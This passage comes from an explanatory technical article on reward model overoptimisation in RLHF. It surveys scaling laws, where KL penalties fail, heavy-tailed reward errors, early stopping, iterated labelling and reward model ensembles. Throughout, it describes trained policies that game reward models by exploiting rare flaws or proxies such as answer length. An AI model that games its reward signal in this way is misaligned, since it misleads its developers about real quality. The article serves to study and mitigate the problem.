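Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before gold reward began to fall. Under reinforcement learning, b fell steadily as reward model size increased, while the value of a hardly changed. Small changes in b have large effects. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the highest gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with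 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent normal noise would only slow the rise, so it can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

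Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it recurs across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. But the evidence for that exact formula is weak, because a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

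The main revision concerns data, whose effect Gao and colleagues couldn't describe with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(K, log M))

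More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, so further optimisation only risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the number of answers worth sampling therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained much smaller reward models on them. The highest gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was clearly very slow. By the formula, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The same form fitted when simulated disagreement had reversed a third of the labels. The researchers trained no policies and instead selected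 or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written.

None of these formulas contains pairwise accuracy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same average loss on test pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they withstand it. The gold reward barely fell with imperfect copies of one gold model, however many answers they sampled, but it fell noticeably with nearly every imperfect copy of another, though these were about as accurate. The second gold model had learned from data with 15 percent of the labels flipped, which may explain some of the decline.

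### What a KL penalty can prevent

In reinforcement learning, the usual safeguard is a KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can fail. A policy has three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent quality and 40 percent some irrelevant feature. Suppose only the rare answer has the feature, so that the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The ideal policy then depends on the penalty weight β:

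| Policy | Share of the rare, worst answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

With a moderate penalty, optimisation improves the answers, because the reward model correctly prefers the best answer to the middling one. As the penalty weakens further, the rare answer becomes the most likely.

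The same reasoning shows that a limit on KL divergence gives little protection. If the starting policy writes a kind of answer with probability δ, a policy that writes only that kind can have a KL divergence of just log(1/δ). This is 6.9 for a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000, and 13.8 for one in a million. Some training runs reach a KL divergence of more than 200, which is enough to find flaws so rare that no test on the starting policy's answers could detect them.

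A low average error in testing therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the gold reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the gold reward. The average weights each answer by how often the starting policy writes it, but the trained policy may mostly write answers that had almost no weight in that average. Best-of-N is safer in this respect because it makes no answer more than N times as likely, so a flaw that affects a share δ of answers affects at most N × δ of the chosen ones. This bound guarantees that fewer than 1 percent of chosen answers have the flaw if it affects fewer than one in 1,600 answers for best-of-16, or one in 100,000 for best-of-1,000.

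These limits describe the worst case, and training has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. A run that samples a million answers will probably never find a flaw that appears once in ten billion answers. But training can reach many flaws gradually. If a reward model overrates length, each extra sentence raises the score a little, and the policy can end up writing absurdly long answers that it would never have written at the start.

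Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed rewards, even a tiny KL divergence from the starting policy can be unsafe. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t². About one in a million of the starting policy's answers is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. If a new policy writes such answers 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10 points with no gain in quality, and the KL divergence is only 0.08. With errors above a million points, the policy could get the same 10 points from one answer in 100,000, at a KL divergence of 0.0002. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, writing answers with errors above 1,000 points 1 percent of the time would take a KL divergence of about 5,000.

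The proof doesn't require errors to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are independent of quality and not heavy-tailed, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. It doesn't hold in the three-answer example, where the largest error falls on the worst answer, so the penalty can fail there even without a heavy tail.

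The reward models they tested gave little sign of heavy tails. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chatbot were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for strings of text with very high scores. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average answer, but the chatbot was very unlikely to write it. Using it in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. A KL penalty easily prevents that kind of exploit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. However, scores on familiar prompts are limited evidence about errors on the new answers a policy writes late in training.

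Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but at any given distance from that point, the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Stopping before the decline

If the gold reward rises before it falls, a developer can stop near the peak. This remedy requires the least from a reward model, which only has to be good enough to produce some improvement first. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. For best-of-N, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a method for tuning N. Huang (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proves that a well-chosen N can give the best possible result, but only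 if the starting policy is likely enough to produce good answers.

The reward model's own score can't reveal the peak, because it keeps rising. A developer needs some independent judgement of the answers, and how many labels she needs depends on which answers she has labelled. With the 99.8 percent accurate reward model, she would need about 3,000 labels on random answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing a bad one. Labelling just three answers, each picked by best-of-1,000, gives the same chance, though the policy still has to write 3,000 answers.

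Gui and colleagues tested a similar limit on N. They used half the prompts in each task to decide whether to sample fewer than 32 answers, and the other half to measure the effect. In the six combinations where poor programs received high scores, the limit raised the share of correct picks by 9.2 percentage points. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because most needed no limit.

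Early stopping gives up whatever improvement a better reward model would have allowed. A single stopping point, like a single penalty weight, is also a compromise between different kinds of prompts.

### Labeling the policy's new answers

Developers can also collect fresh labels as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. This addresses the shift in answers that Ackermann and colleagues describe. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by

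b × d × log k

A second stage adds 0.69 × b × d, a third adds 0.41 × b × d and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with small models. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model labeled new answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, which fits the shrinking steps in the formula. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

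Results were best when the reward model trained on the labels from all rounds. Part of that benefit comes from having four times as many labels. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also did much better than those in the first round, so fresh labels help even when their number stays the same.

Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, so a developer who plans to fix the reward model later should keep an early copy of the policy.

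A developer who collects fresh labels during training can start with a less accurate reward model. The model only has to be right about the answers the policy writes between now and the next round of labels. The best of these answers need the most attention, because training will favor them and reward models tend to be least accurate on them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score answers. They had GPT-4.1 refine each rubric by finding what distinguished two strong answers to the same prompt. When the answers came from a stronger language model instead of a weaker one, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 33.5 to 36.8 percent on general prompts and from 22.4 to 26.5 percent on medical ones. GPT-4.1 also judged the final comparisons, so the gains show better agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences,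 which may differ from people's.

### Combining several reward models

Several reward models may be harder to exploit at once than a single one. Suppose three reward models each overrate one answer in 1,000, and the developer uses the lowest of their three scores. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one answer in a billion. If they share the same flaw, they will all overrate the same one in 1,000, and the developer gains nothing by using three.

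Real reward models fall somewhere in between. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using a group of reward models helps reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separately pretrained language models and not just from separate fine-tuning runs. But some exploits worked against every member, because all of them made similar errors. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using only the latest one, at least with their smallest models. Groups of larger reward models did better.

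Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging several reward models can help. Correlated errors limit the benefit, just as they do when averaging over many answers. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

If errors don't have heavy tails, the top-scoring answer out of N is on average at most 2 × √(2v × log N) worse than the truly best one, where v is the variance of the error in the reward models' average score. Using five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers this limit by 23 percent compared with using one. Adding more models with the same correlation can't lower it by more than 29 percent in total.

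Some developers treat disagreement within the group as a warning sign, but this catches only errors that members don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every reward model adds half a point to answers with bulleted lists, the scores are exactly what they would be if lists really made answers half a point better.

A developer needs evidence from outside the group to tell the two cases apart. A stronger language model can serve as a check, but its errors look like errors shared by the whole group. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks that work in different ways, such as a separate judge and a program that tests the answer, because their mistakes are less likely to coincide.
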